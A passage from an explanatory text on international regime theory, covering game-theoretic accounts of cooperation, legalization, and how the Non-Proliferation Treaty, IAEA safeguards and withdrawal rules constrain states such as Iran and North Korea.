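He compares the shortage of information in world politics to the market for used cars, which the economist George Akerlof analysed. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer less for every car. Owners of good cars then keep them, and sales that would have benefited both sides never take place. In the same way, a government that thinks its partner is better informed may turn down a beneficial agreement. The states keenest to join may also be the least useful partners, because weak states have much to gain from sharing research and little to contribute, while the strong states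 that the scheme needs have less reason to join.

A government most needs to know what its partner intends, how strongly it holds its preferences and whether it would keep an agreement once circumstances turned against it, but this information is hard to get. Keohane concludes that governments which keep their decision-making closed to outsiders will find it harder to take part in regimes, because others cannot judge how far to rely on them. More open and apparently disorganised governments have an advantage. Under the GATT and the Bretton Woods monetary regime, officials of different countries came to know one another, sometimes saw each other's confidential papers and questioned each other's assumptions. But talk alone is not enough, and Keohane quotes the economist Susan Strange, who observed that in the 1970s governments exchanged soft words in trade organisations while acting harshly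 on their own.

A regime also makes bargaining easier. When many issues affect one another, a new agreement on one may disturb existing agreements on others. Negotiators can check it against one set of rules more easily than against every earlier deal. Negotiators who discuss several issues together can also make side-payments, conceding on one issue in return for a gain on another. Keohane therefore expects demand for regimes to grow as issues become more closely connected.

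Linking issues also makes cheating less attractive. Suppose that partners who discover a breach retaliate on other matters too, so that the cheat's payoff after discovery falls from 1 to 0. If T = 5, R = 3 and discovery takes four rounds, the lowest δ at which restraint is the better choice falls from 0.84 to 0.80. On these figures, halving the time to discovery instead would help more, lowering the threshold to 0.71.

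Regimes can also make it harder to link issues. Governments tend to divide their work the way international bodies do, so issues under separate regimes end up with separate ministries. A ministry is unlikely to accept a loss on an issue it cares about just because another ministry says the whole package serves the national interest.

Reputation works much like linkage, except that the penalty comes from future partners. If a government breaks one agreement, other governments may be less willing to sign the next. A regime strengthens this effect by giving governments a common standard for judging one another's records and a place to discuss them. Keohane acknowledges that regimes have no coercive resources of their own, so member states usually have to impose any sanctions for a breach.

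These services help explain why a regime may outlast the conditions that produced it. Keohane borrows a model from the economist Oliver Williamson in which communication and cooperation among firms encourage each other. The model has two stable states, one with a lot of both and one with little of either. Firms need much better conditions to move from the low state to the high one than to stay in the high one. If the same is true of governments, building a regime between suspicious rivals is harder than maintaining one between established partners, and the survival of old regimes is weak evidence that new ones can be built.

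### Focal points and common knowledge

A government can know a partner's preferences and still not know what the partner will do. In the game about technical standards, two states could know each other's payoffs exactly and still choose incompatible equipment. The same problem arises in repeated games, because many patterns of restraint can be equilibria when δ is high enough.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had made no arrangement and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice was better in itself, but each person could guess that the other would think of it. Such a solution is now called a focal point, meaning one that people choose because they think others expect them to choose it.

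A focal point has to stand out, and simple limits stand out more than finely graded ones. Schelling gave the example of poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussion, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. The most effective tacit limit may therefore differ from the one negotiators would choose on its merits. A treaty can make a less obvious limit focal by writing it down, which is one of the simplest ways a regime makes expectations converge.

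Writing it down in public matters because what each state expects depends on what it thinks the other expects. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis used this idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how conventions hold. In the assurance game with w = 3, suppose state A is certain that B likes mutual restraint best. A also knows that B will hold back only if B is at least two-thirds confident that A will do the same. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is that confident, A can be at most 60 per cent confident that B will hold back. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so A races. A's doubt about B's confidence in A is enough to prevent mutual restraint, even though both states want it and A knows they do.

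To solve this problem, A needs evidence about what B believes, and B needs to know that A has it. A private assurance to A about B's wishes would not be enough. Public commitments, joint inspections, and meetings where each government hears the others accept the same text can meet both needs, if the governments believe what they hear.

### Unequal gains

The payoffs so far have assumed that a state cares only about its own gains. Joseph Grieco objected in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states also care about how much their partners gain, because today's partner may use its gains as tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's utility, U, as

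U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff and k measures how much the state cares about the gap. Grieco held that k is always above zero and rises with distrust.

Suppose an agreement would give A 3 and B 5, while without it each would get 1. A gains in absolute terms by signing, but its utility from the agreement is 3 − 2k, so it will refuse if k is above 1. Even an equal agreement becomes harder to keep, because a state that cheats also values getting ahead of the other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with cheating discovered after one round, the lowest δ at which restraint is worthwhile rises from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.78 at k = 1.

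Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the objection applies fully only when there are two states and they care a great deal about the gap between their gains. It weakens quickly as the number of states grows. If A gains 2 from an agreement, B gains 3 and a third state gains nothing, A falls behind B by 1 but moves ahead of the third state by 2. If A refuses and B finds another partner, A may end up worse off. Stein had already noted a related limit in 1982, that not every pair of states can be in pure opposition when there are more than two.

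If Snidal is right, concern about relative gains is not a good general reason to expect that regimes won't form. His argument is weaker for two leading powers that each see the other as their only serious threat, which is close to the special case he describes. Even these powers can cooperate if they adjust the terms. An agreement that gave A and B 4 each would be worth 4 to A whatever the value of k, and Grieco himself expected states to seek compensation that kept their gains in balance.

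### Choosing between equilibria

States may also agree that they need a regime but fight over its terms. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argued that scholars of regimes had concentrated on how states escape results that are bad for everyone. In communications, governments were often disputing which of several efficient results to adopt, and any move from one to another helped one side at the other's expense. A state could use its power to settle such a dispute by determining who took part, who moved first or what others would lose by refusing.

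Stein had described the same problem with two cars at a crossroads. A rule that Cadillacs go first would prevent collisions, and so would a rule that the car on the right goes first. The Cadillac rule always favours the same drivers, and Stein calls such arrangements "coordination for the powerful". The right-hand rule lets each driver go first some of the time.

Such a dispute can change what states prefer, as it did with radio frequencies. Under the system Stein describes, governments agreed on the uses of each part of the spectrum, and a country could then take a free frequency and register it. This prevented most interference but favoured countries that started broadcasting early. As the number of states grew, developing countries asked for planned allocation. Some now preferred a jammed frequency to having none, because the other broadcaster might give up. Interference was no longer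 their worst result, so a convention could no longer enforce itself. Krasner found that developing countries won some changes, helped by their votes in the International Telecommunication Union and their ability to interfere with other countries' signals.

A long future can make these disputes worse. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon argued that a high δ, the weight states give to future payoffs, makes an agreement easier to enforce but gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for longer. Haggard and Simmons also say that theories based on common interests pay too little attention to the inequalities that regimes can entrench.

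### Misread signals and many players

Mistakes about other states matter only when a government's choice depends on what it expects them to do. Stein finds that misperception can cause avoidable conflict, but also cooperation that the states would have avoided had they understood each other. Misperception changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because both states race whatever they expect, but it can decide the result in an assurance game, where each state prefers to hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

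In repeated play, one side may mistake the other's restraint for cheating. If the chance of this is 5 per cent in each round, an agreement that relies on permanent retaliation has only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds. Tit for tat is milder, but a single mistake can still start a long run of alternating retaliation, in which one side punishes a breach that never happened, the other responds in the next round, and the pattern repeats. With T = 5 and S = 0, each side then averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. More forgiveness ends the retaliation sooner but also weakens the deterrent to real cheating. Better verification is one way to reduce both problems.

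Restraint is also harder to sustain in a larger group. Suppose that restraint is worthwhile only if every other member also holds back, and that each state needs to be at least two-thirds confident of this. Suppose also that each state sees a 90 per cent chance that any other member will hold back, independently of the rest. In a group of four, its confidence that all three others will hold back is about 73 per cent, which is enough. In a group of five, it is about 66 per cent, just below the threshold. Cheats are also harder to identify and punish in a large group, and each member may hope that others will do it.

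Keohane thought the problem was manageable because most bargains depend on a few governments that can watch one another closely. Regimes can also reserve benefits for members. For example, only members of the International Energy Agency have a right to oil under its emergency sharing scheme, although outsiders may benefit if the scheme deters an embargo. These benefits encourage states to join, but they do not make it easier to check whether members are restraining themselves.

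### What the payoffs leave out

All these calculations take the payoffs as given. Haggard and Simmons warn that working out which game governments are playing may be as hard as solving it, and that analysts are tempted to choose payoffs to fit the result they already know. An analyst who sees two states racing can call the game a prisoner's dilemma, or an assurance game in which the states trusted each other too little. Both descriptions fit the race equally well but imply different remedies. To choose between them, the analyst needs evidence of what the governments wanted and believed.

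Payoffs also depend on social relationships. Keohane imagines that the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma belong to the Mafia. Each expects other members to kill him if he confesses, so silence becomes the dominant strategy and the dilemma disappears. A prisoner who would feel tormented by betraying his partner also has different payoffs. Neither kind of prisoner is irrational, but the game cannot explain how the Mafia or the prisoner's conscience arose. Keohane acknowledged this limit in 1982, writing that legal and sociological approaches were better suited to tracing how norms develop.

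Stein went further and denied that regimes need principles. His example is OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, which he regards as a regime without them. That fits his theory, in which a common interest is enough, but Krasner's definition requires principles. Stein's theory also doesn't explain why governments would protest that a breach was wrong as well as harmful to their interests.

The strategic account relies most heavily on shared meaning when it deals with cheating. It uses n for the number of rounds before one side discovers a breach, and so treats a breach as a fact that only has to be found. France's import restrictions of 1968 were public from the start. If France's partners had automatically retaliated against every restriction the rules did not clearly permit, they would have set off a trade conflict. Whether they retaliated depended on a shared judgement about what the restrictions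 meant, which they could not have reached from the payoffs alone.

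## How a regime narrows a government's choices

France's partners judged its import restrictions after the French government had imposed them. A regime can also affect a decision earlier, while a government is still making it. Ruggie held that regimes limit their members' discretion, but he did not explain how. Discretion can be treated as a set of options. A regime removes some, makes others less attractive and adds new ones.

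### One decision, before and after joining

A state without nuclear weapons might consider enriching uranium. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges can raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors, or to about 90 per cent for weapons. The same machines can do both, so a government that builds a plant for fuel also moves closer to a bomb, whatever its intentions.

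The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, does not ban uranium enrichment. Article IV affirms every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them, and Article III requires those states to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections. A state without nuclear weapons that joins may therefore still enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, but only under safeguards.

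| Option | Outside the treaty | Inside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich uranium for fuel and admit inspectors | Lawful | Lawful |
| Enrich uranium in a plant hidden from inspectors | No breach of this treaty | A breach of Article III |
| Make a nuclear weapon | No breach of this treaty | A breach of Article II |
| Buy nuclear equipment from members | Only with safeguards on the material involved | The same, plus a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of technology |

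After it joins, the state can still physically do everything in the table, but it can no longer run a hidden plant without breaking its obligations. The last row shows that the treaty also affects states outside it, because members must attach safeguards to what they sell to those states.

A regime also makes some lawful choices harder to justify. The treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment. The 3.67 per cent limit mentioned in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) came from a separate agreement with Iran in 2015. A member may enrich uranium to 60 per cent under inspection without breaking the treaty, but few civilian uses require that level, and other governments will ask why.

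### Rules that create what they govern

The philosopher John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), distinguished rules that regulate an activity from rules that constitute it. The rule about which side of the road to use regulates driving, since people could drive before it existed. The rules of chess constitute the game, since nobody could checkmate an opponent without them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty both regulates an existing activity and creates a legal status. Article III regulates enrichment, which would exist without the treaty. Article IX creates the status of "nuclear-weapon State", which it defines as a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its arsenal. A government that builds a bomb now does not gain the status by doing so, and can only try to persuade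 other governments to change the definition.

Constitutive rules also create options. A member can obtain the IAEA's conclusion that its nuclear material remains in peaceful use, a conclusion that a government outside the system could not give itself. Members can also make claims on one another. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, counts 22 rights that belong to every party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and insists that Iran will demand them for as long as it remains a party (Khatiri, 2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*).

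Non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states instead have voluntary agreements that cover selected facilities and let them withdraw material.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes three ways international rules vary. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far states authorise third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules.

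| Dimension | Strong example | Weak example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives inviolable at any time, wherever they are | The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on European security, whose signatories made clear that it was not legally binding |
| Precision | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has detailed rules on substances that damage the ozone layer | A labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement requires "high labor standards" |
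| Delegation | The European Court of Human Rights can give binding judgments | The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water gives almost no legal authority to third parties |

When a state breaks a legal obligation, the injured state can claim reparation and retaliate within limits, for example by withdrawing a trade concession of equal value. Under a non-binding text, it can still protest and apply political pressure, but it has no legal claim. Abbott and colleagues were unsure how much this difference matters in practice when no court is involved, but they thought the care governments take over wording suggested that governments believe it matters.

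A precise rule leaves a government less room to interpret it in its own favour, but precise rules do not always restrain more. Abbott and colleagues give the example of motorists who normally drive at 50 miles per hour. A sign that reads "drive slowly" may slow them down, while a limit of 55 will not.

When a rule is vague, each party can choose the reading that suits it, unless the parties have delegated interpretation to a court, which gives that discretion to the judges. The founders of the European Economic Community, for instance, banned price-fixing explicitly but left the European Court to decide which other agreements distorted competition.

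The Non-Proliferation Treaty's obligations are binding but not equally precise. Article II is fairly clear about what non-nuclear-weapon states must not do. Article VI requires all parties, including the nuclear powers, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but sets no timetable and creates no body to judge whether they have done so. Delegation is also uneven, since the IAEA can inspect and report but depends on states to impose penalties.

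Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states often prefer softer commitments, with weaker obligations, less precision or less delegation. A government might accept a looser text when it would refuse a binding one enforced by a court, so stricter law does not always lead to more cooperation.

### Inspection and exposure

A state that joins the treaty must negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which should enter into force within 18 months of the start of talks. The state then declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors check the state's accounts against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to track the material between visits. If they find a discrepancy, the IAEA asks questions and may request more access.

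North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not enter into force until 1992. The government declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The inspections exposed a false declaration but could not establish how much plutonium the country had.

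The IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one nuclear explosive. It also estimates a conversion time for each material. By the agency's definition, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this is the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, excluding transport and final assembly. The agency's standard figures are below.

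| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

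The table also shows that a state could convert highly enriched uranium for use in a weapon in less than the month that the agency allows for detecting its removal. Assembling the weapon would take longer, and Iran would first have to enrich its stock further, but other governments would still have little time to respond. Inspection gives the most warning when a state holds only low-enriched uranium, so the size and enrichment of a stockpile matter even when all of it is under seal.

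Inspectors also need access. Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. It has since allowed visits to undamaged facilities such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that by mid-November 2026 Iran had kept inspectors out of its main sites for more than sixteen months. The agency was supposed to check the uranium enriched to 60 per cent every month. In JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the IAEA also admits that it does not know exactly where a further enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether the plant holds nuclear material.

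Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, claimed that the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Whether or not he was right, inspections can expose a government to attack, a risk that the simple account of cheating leaves out. A government may refuse to reveal a site because it is breaking the rules there or because it expects an enemy to bomb it, and inspectors can't tell which from the refusal alone.

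### Retaliation and lost reputation

Exposure matters partly because it allows other states to respond. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Governments can also act on their own by cutting off trade, aid or nuclear supplies. Even without formal penalties, a known breach may damage the state's reputation.

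Iran has been through this process twice. The Board reported it in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities. When Iran did not obey, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the 2015 nuclear agreement suspended those resolutions and that they took effect again in 2025.

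The second process began on 12 June 2025, when the Board found Iran non-compliant for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran the next day. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any penalty, so new sanctions are unlikely.

Retaliation can fail because of a veto, but it can also fail when a state expects much the same consequences whether it complies or refuses. Iran is already under sanctions and at war, so the threat of another resolution probably adds little pressure. If its leaders believe that the United States and Israel will attack whether or not they admit inspectors, the attacks give them no reason to admit them. Retaliation restrains a government only if the government expects it to stop when the breach stops.

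Iran's opponents could reply that refusing inspection makes an attack more likely. But that would restrain Iran only if its leaders believed that admitting inspectors would make them safer, so the assurance that Iran won't be attacked if it admits them has to be as credible as the threat of attack if it refuses.

### Laws, courts and ministries

A treaty can also restrain a government through domestic law. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of the law that courts apply, while in others, such as Britain, parliament usually has to pass a statute first. Once the treaty has force in domestic law, a minister who wants to break it may also have to break or change that law.

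Nuclear safeguards depend heavily on members' domestic institutions. A member needs a national system to account for its nuclear material, so it usually has a regulator, licences for its plants and laws requiring operators to report their material. A government that wanted a secret enrichment plant would have to hide it from many of its own officials or bring them into the plan, and any of them might object or leak it.

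Domestic reporting can expose conduct that a government may not have ordered. In 2004, while preparing fuller declarations under a stronger inspection agreement, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. The government denied having authorised the work. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council.

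This channel is weak where a government controls the courts and officials fear to object. It can also work against the regime. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation under a law its parliament had passed in 2025. Abbott and colleagues explain that states must carry out treaties whatever their domestic law requires, so the 2025 law does not release Iran from its obligations. But an Iranian official who let an inspector in could be breaking Iranian law by complying with the treaty.

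### The duty to give reasons

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments seldom break a treaty because they have calculated that they would gain by it. More often, they fail to comply because the terms are ambiguous, they lack the means, or conditions have changed since they signed. The Chayeses thought that questioning, reporting and help would usually do more than punishment to secure compliance, because most governments need to remain members in good standing of the organisations through which they deal with one another.

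When others question a government's conduct, it has to find a reason they might accept. Abbott and colleagues note that once states have adopted a legal rule, they can no longer legitimately argue purely from interest or power. They have to argue about the text, the facts and the permitted exceptions. Officials who expect this may drop a policy they cannot defend, or change it until they can. For example, a government that wanted to enrich uranium to 60 per cent would have to explain what the material was for.

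Iran's recent statements fit this description in part. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September 2026 that the military strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". In November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, insisted that Iran had not stopped meeting its obligations. Both officials excused Iran's conduct without rejecting the rules, which implies that Iran still has obligations to the IAEA.

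A good excuse should cover the conduct it defends. Danger at a bombed plant may explain why inspectors cannot enter the building, but not why Iran has not given the agency updated reports on the material. Fear of another attack might explain the lack of reports, but that is a different defence, and it would apply for as long as the threat lasted. President Masoud Pezeshkian has also offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic deal, which treats an existing obligation as a concession.

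The duty to justify also works only if the audience agrees on what counts as a good reason. Russia and China joined Iran in arguing that the referral had no legal basis, while the Western governments that proposed it rejected Iran's account. When the audience is divided, a government can appeal to those most likely to accept its excuse. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in 1996 that ambitious agreements need enforcement as well as discussion. Whether they are right depends partly on the measured effects of treaties.

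### Habit and identity

All these channels assume that officials at least consider breaking the rule. James March and Johan Olsen, in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (1998), distinguished two ways of deciding. Under the "logic of consequences", people compare the likely results of each option. Under the "logic of appropriateness", they ask what kind of situation they are in, who they are and what someone in their position ought to do, so they may not consider breaking the rule at all.

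Suppose the state in our example has belonged to the treaty for forty years, and its energy ministry decides to enrich uranium for fuel. The officials call the IAEA because that is how their ministry starts a nuclear project, and nobody drafts a plan for a hidden plant. A rule that keeps officials from even considering an option would limit a government's discretion especially deeply, because it would not depend on constant inspection or threats.

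It breaks down when people disagree about what the situation is, or when two roles conflict. Iran's leaders represent a party to the treaty and also lead a country at war. An official can think it proper to honour the treaty in the first role and to seek a deterrent in the second. The former Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Khatiri reports that in October 2026 a member of the parliament's leadership suggested that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, might revise it.

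Calculation is hard to rule out here, as it was with the restraints in the Korean War. If the ministry came to have little to lose by cheating and still did not try it, that would be evidence of habit. The political scientist Kjell Goldmann raised another difficulty in 2005, that March and Olsen do not clearly separate the reasoning of individuals from that of organisations. A ministry may follow routine while its minister calculates. March and Olsen themselves thought that most decisions involved both logics.

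### The discretion that states keep

Governments also write some freedom into the rules. A reservation, made when a state joins, exempts it from a particular provision. An escape clause lets it suspend an obligation in defined circumstances. A withdrawal clause lets it leave the agreement. Some obligations are less strict from the start, such as those in the UN climate convention that parties carry out in light of their national priorities.

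How much a regime limits a government depends heavily on who decides whether the conditions for an exception have been met. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments interfere with certain rights during war or another emergency that threatens "the life of the nation", but a court can review their claims. Most arms control agreements let a state that wants to withdraw decide for itself whether the conditions for withdrawal have been met.

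Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) lists four conditions: the party must notify all the other parties, notify the Security Council, state the events that it thinks justify leaving, and do so three months in advance.

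The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took the basic wording of its withdrawal clause from the 1963 test ban, then added requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons. The Soviet Union thought the clause unnecessary because sovereign states could always leave. The United States insisted on one, saying that the Senate would not otherwise ratify the treaty. West Germany and Italy feared being permanently bound to do without nuclear weapons even if NATO dissolved. Egypt wanted to limit the grounds for leaving to breaches of the treaty or the supply of nuclear weapons to another state, while Brazil and Nigeria wanted broader grounds.

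The treaty's withdrawal terms slow a state's departure and require it to give reasons, but the state still makes the decision. According to Nielsen and Simpson, the Security Council may examine and judge those reasons but cannot veto the withdrawal. They also found that the negotiators had mainly imagined a state leaving because another member had broken the treaty or because it faced a threat from outside. The negotiators seem to have given little thought to a member leaving without such a cause.

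North Korea invoked the treaty's withdrawal clause twice. It gave notice in March 1993, during the dispute over inspections, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day's notice remained. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records that the IAEA Board declared North Korea in further non-compliance the next month and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. By 2011 the treaty's members had issued no statement on the withdrawal.

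In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argue that an escape clause can help a trade agreement last. Governments cannot foresee every domestic crisis, and a government that could never suspend its obligations might refuse to sign the agreement or might break it openly. An escape clause lets the government suspend its obligations temporarily and then resume them. They add that using the clause must carry a penalty, or governments would use it all the time.

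Suppose that restricting imports is worth 2 to a government in a normal year and 8 in a crisis. If the escape clause requires compensation worth between 2 and 8, the government will use it only in a crisis. If the compensation were below 2, the government would restrict imports every year, and if it were above 8, the government would never use the clause.

The argument fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty less well. A country can lift an import quota and compensate its partners, but once it has a bomb, other states cannot easily undo that. A state can also build up expertise and material as a member and keep them when it leaves. The better argument for Article X, which allows withdrawal, is that without it some states that worried about giving up nuclear weapons for ever might not have joined. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, as UNODA notes, and kept the right to withdraw.

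Iran had not used its right to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by late November 2026. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called for a study of withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026). On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of the parliament's national security commission, confirmed that members had drafted and registered bills to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. He promised that parliament would act quickly once the state's leaders had decided.

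Leaving would end Iran's claim to the rights of a member. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the same commission, warned that other governments could take withdrawal as a move towards nuclear weapons and act against Iran. His warning suggests that leaving could still harm Iran, even though Article X lets Iran judge its own reasons for doing so. The three months' notice would give other governments time to bargain or threaten. It would offer less protection against a state that already held highly enriched uranium, since the IAEA estimates that converting such material for use in a weapon takes weeks at most.

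## Whether regimes change what states do

Iran's leaders can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty once they decide that the country's interests require it. Sceptics think states likewise comply with any regime only for as long as power and interest lead them to, and would behave much the same without it.

### The sceptics and their opponents

Susan Strange argued, in the same 1982 issue of *International Organization* as Krasner's definition, that the concept of a regime did harm because it drew attention away from power and interest, which she regarded as the direct causes of what states do. In a passage that Krasner quotes, she says that the arrangements people call regimes are easily upset when the states behind them gain or lose bargaining power, or see their interests differently.

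The realist John Mearsheimer took a similar view in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95), arguing that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have minimal influence of their own. He thought the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace in Europe during the Cold War, and that NATO was mainly a tool the Americans used to manage their side of it.

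The same argument appears in current debates about arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that the United States' rivals arm themselves because they have hostile political goals, and that they negotiate over arms to gain an advantage.

Krasner called Strange's position "conventional structural" and thought it was probably the most common one among scholars of international relations. He contrasted it with two others. In the first, the "modified structural" view of Keohane and Stein, power and interest usually determine behaviour directly. A regime can still matter where independent choices would lead to a result that nobody wants, but not where each state wants only to widen the gap between itself and the others.

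The third view is called "Grotian" after Hugo Grotius, the 17th-century Dutch jurist. Raymond Hopkins and Donald Puchala, who studied food and colonialism for the 1982 issue, found regimes in every area of international relations, even in rivalry between major powers. They argued that leaders nearly always see themselves as bound by principles, norms and rules.

Structural and Grotian theorists disagree partly about what needs explaining. Structural theorists assume that states pursue their own interests and treat a regime as a departure from the normal case, whereas Grotians treat regimes as normal. Both can therefore take the same state's compliance with the rules as confirmation of their own theory.

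If Strange is right, a state's conduct should change soon after its power or interests do, whatever the regime requires. The useful evidence comes from cases where the rules conflict with a government's immediate interests. Haggard and Simmons also judge a regime's strength by such cases. They pointed out in 1987 that little research had examined whether regimes matter.

Keohane and Lisa Martin answered Mearsheimer in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They accepted that states create institutions to serve their interests and that powerful states shape those institutions, but denied that this makes institutions ineffective. Governments spend money and political effort on institutions, which would be puzzling if they expected nothing in return.

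This reply shows that governments expect institutions to have effects, but not that institutions actually have them. A government might also join an institution to please voters or put off a difficult decision. Levy and colleagues wrote in 1995 that scholars more or less accepted that institutions matter and had moved on to asking how. Mearsheimer's article had appeared only months earlier, so the agreement was less widespread than they suggested.

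### Why high compliance proves little

States generally comply with the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, critics of the Chayeses, argued in 1996 that this may show only that states sign treaties that require little of them. A government has some idea before joining of whether it will comply. If only governments that intend to comply join, the treaty will have a good record even if it changes nothing. This is a selection effect, and it can lead people to credit a treaty with conduct that its members would have shown without it.

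Downs and his colleagues therefore asked how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Two imaginary pollution treaties show why compliance is a poor substitute for depth as a measure.

| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions that the treaty requires | 5 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Cut that members would have made without it | 6 per cent | 5 per cent |
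| Cut that they actually make | 6 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Members in compliance | All | None |
| Effect of the treaty | None | 25 percentage points |

The rate at which states comply with a treaty does not show how much the treaty changes what they do. A shallow treaty can have no effect even if every member complies, and a treaty that no member fully obeys can still account for most of the reduction its members make.

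Downs and his colleagues thought ambitious treaties need enforcement because a state usually has more to gain by cheating on an agreement that demands more. They argued that the Chayeses had found governments rarely needed punishing only because most treaties demanded little. The same record would also fit the Chayeses' own explanation, that questioning governments and helping them comply is usually enough. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher has to estimate what the members would have done without the treaties.

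### Currency restrictions at the IMF

The best-known attempt at such an estimate concerns Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as buying imports. They cannot formally withdraw the promise, and the IMF does not directly reward countries for making it or punish them for declining. Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that governments make the promise in order to convince markets that they will keep payments free, since breaking a legal promise would damage their reputation. She estimated that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

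von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Each observation is one country in one year. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations, or 26 per cent. The others did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 per cent.

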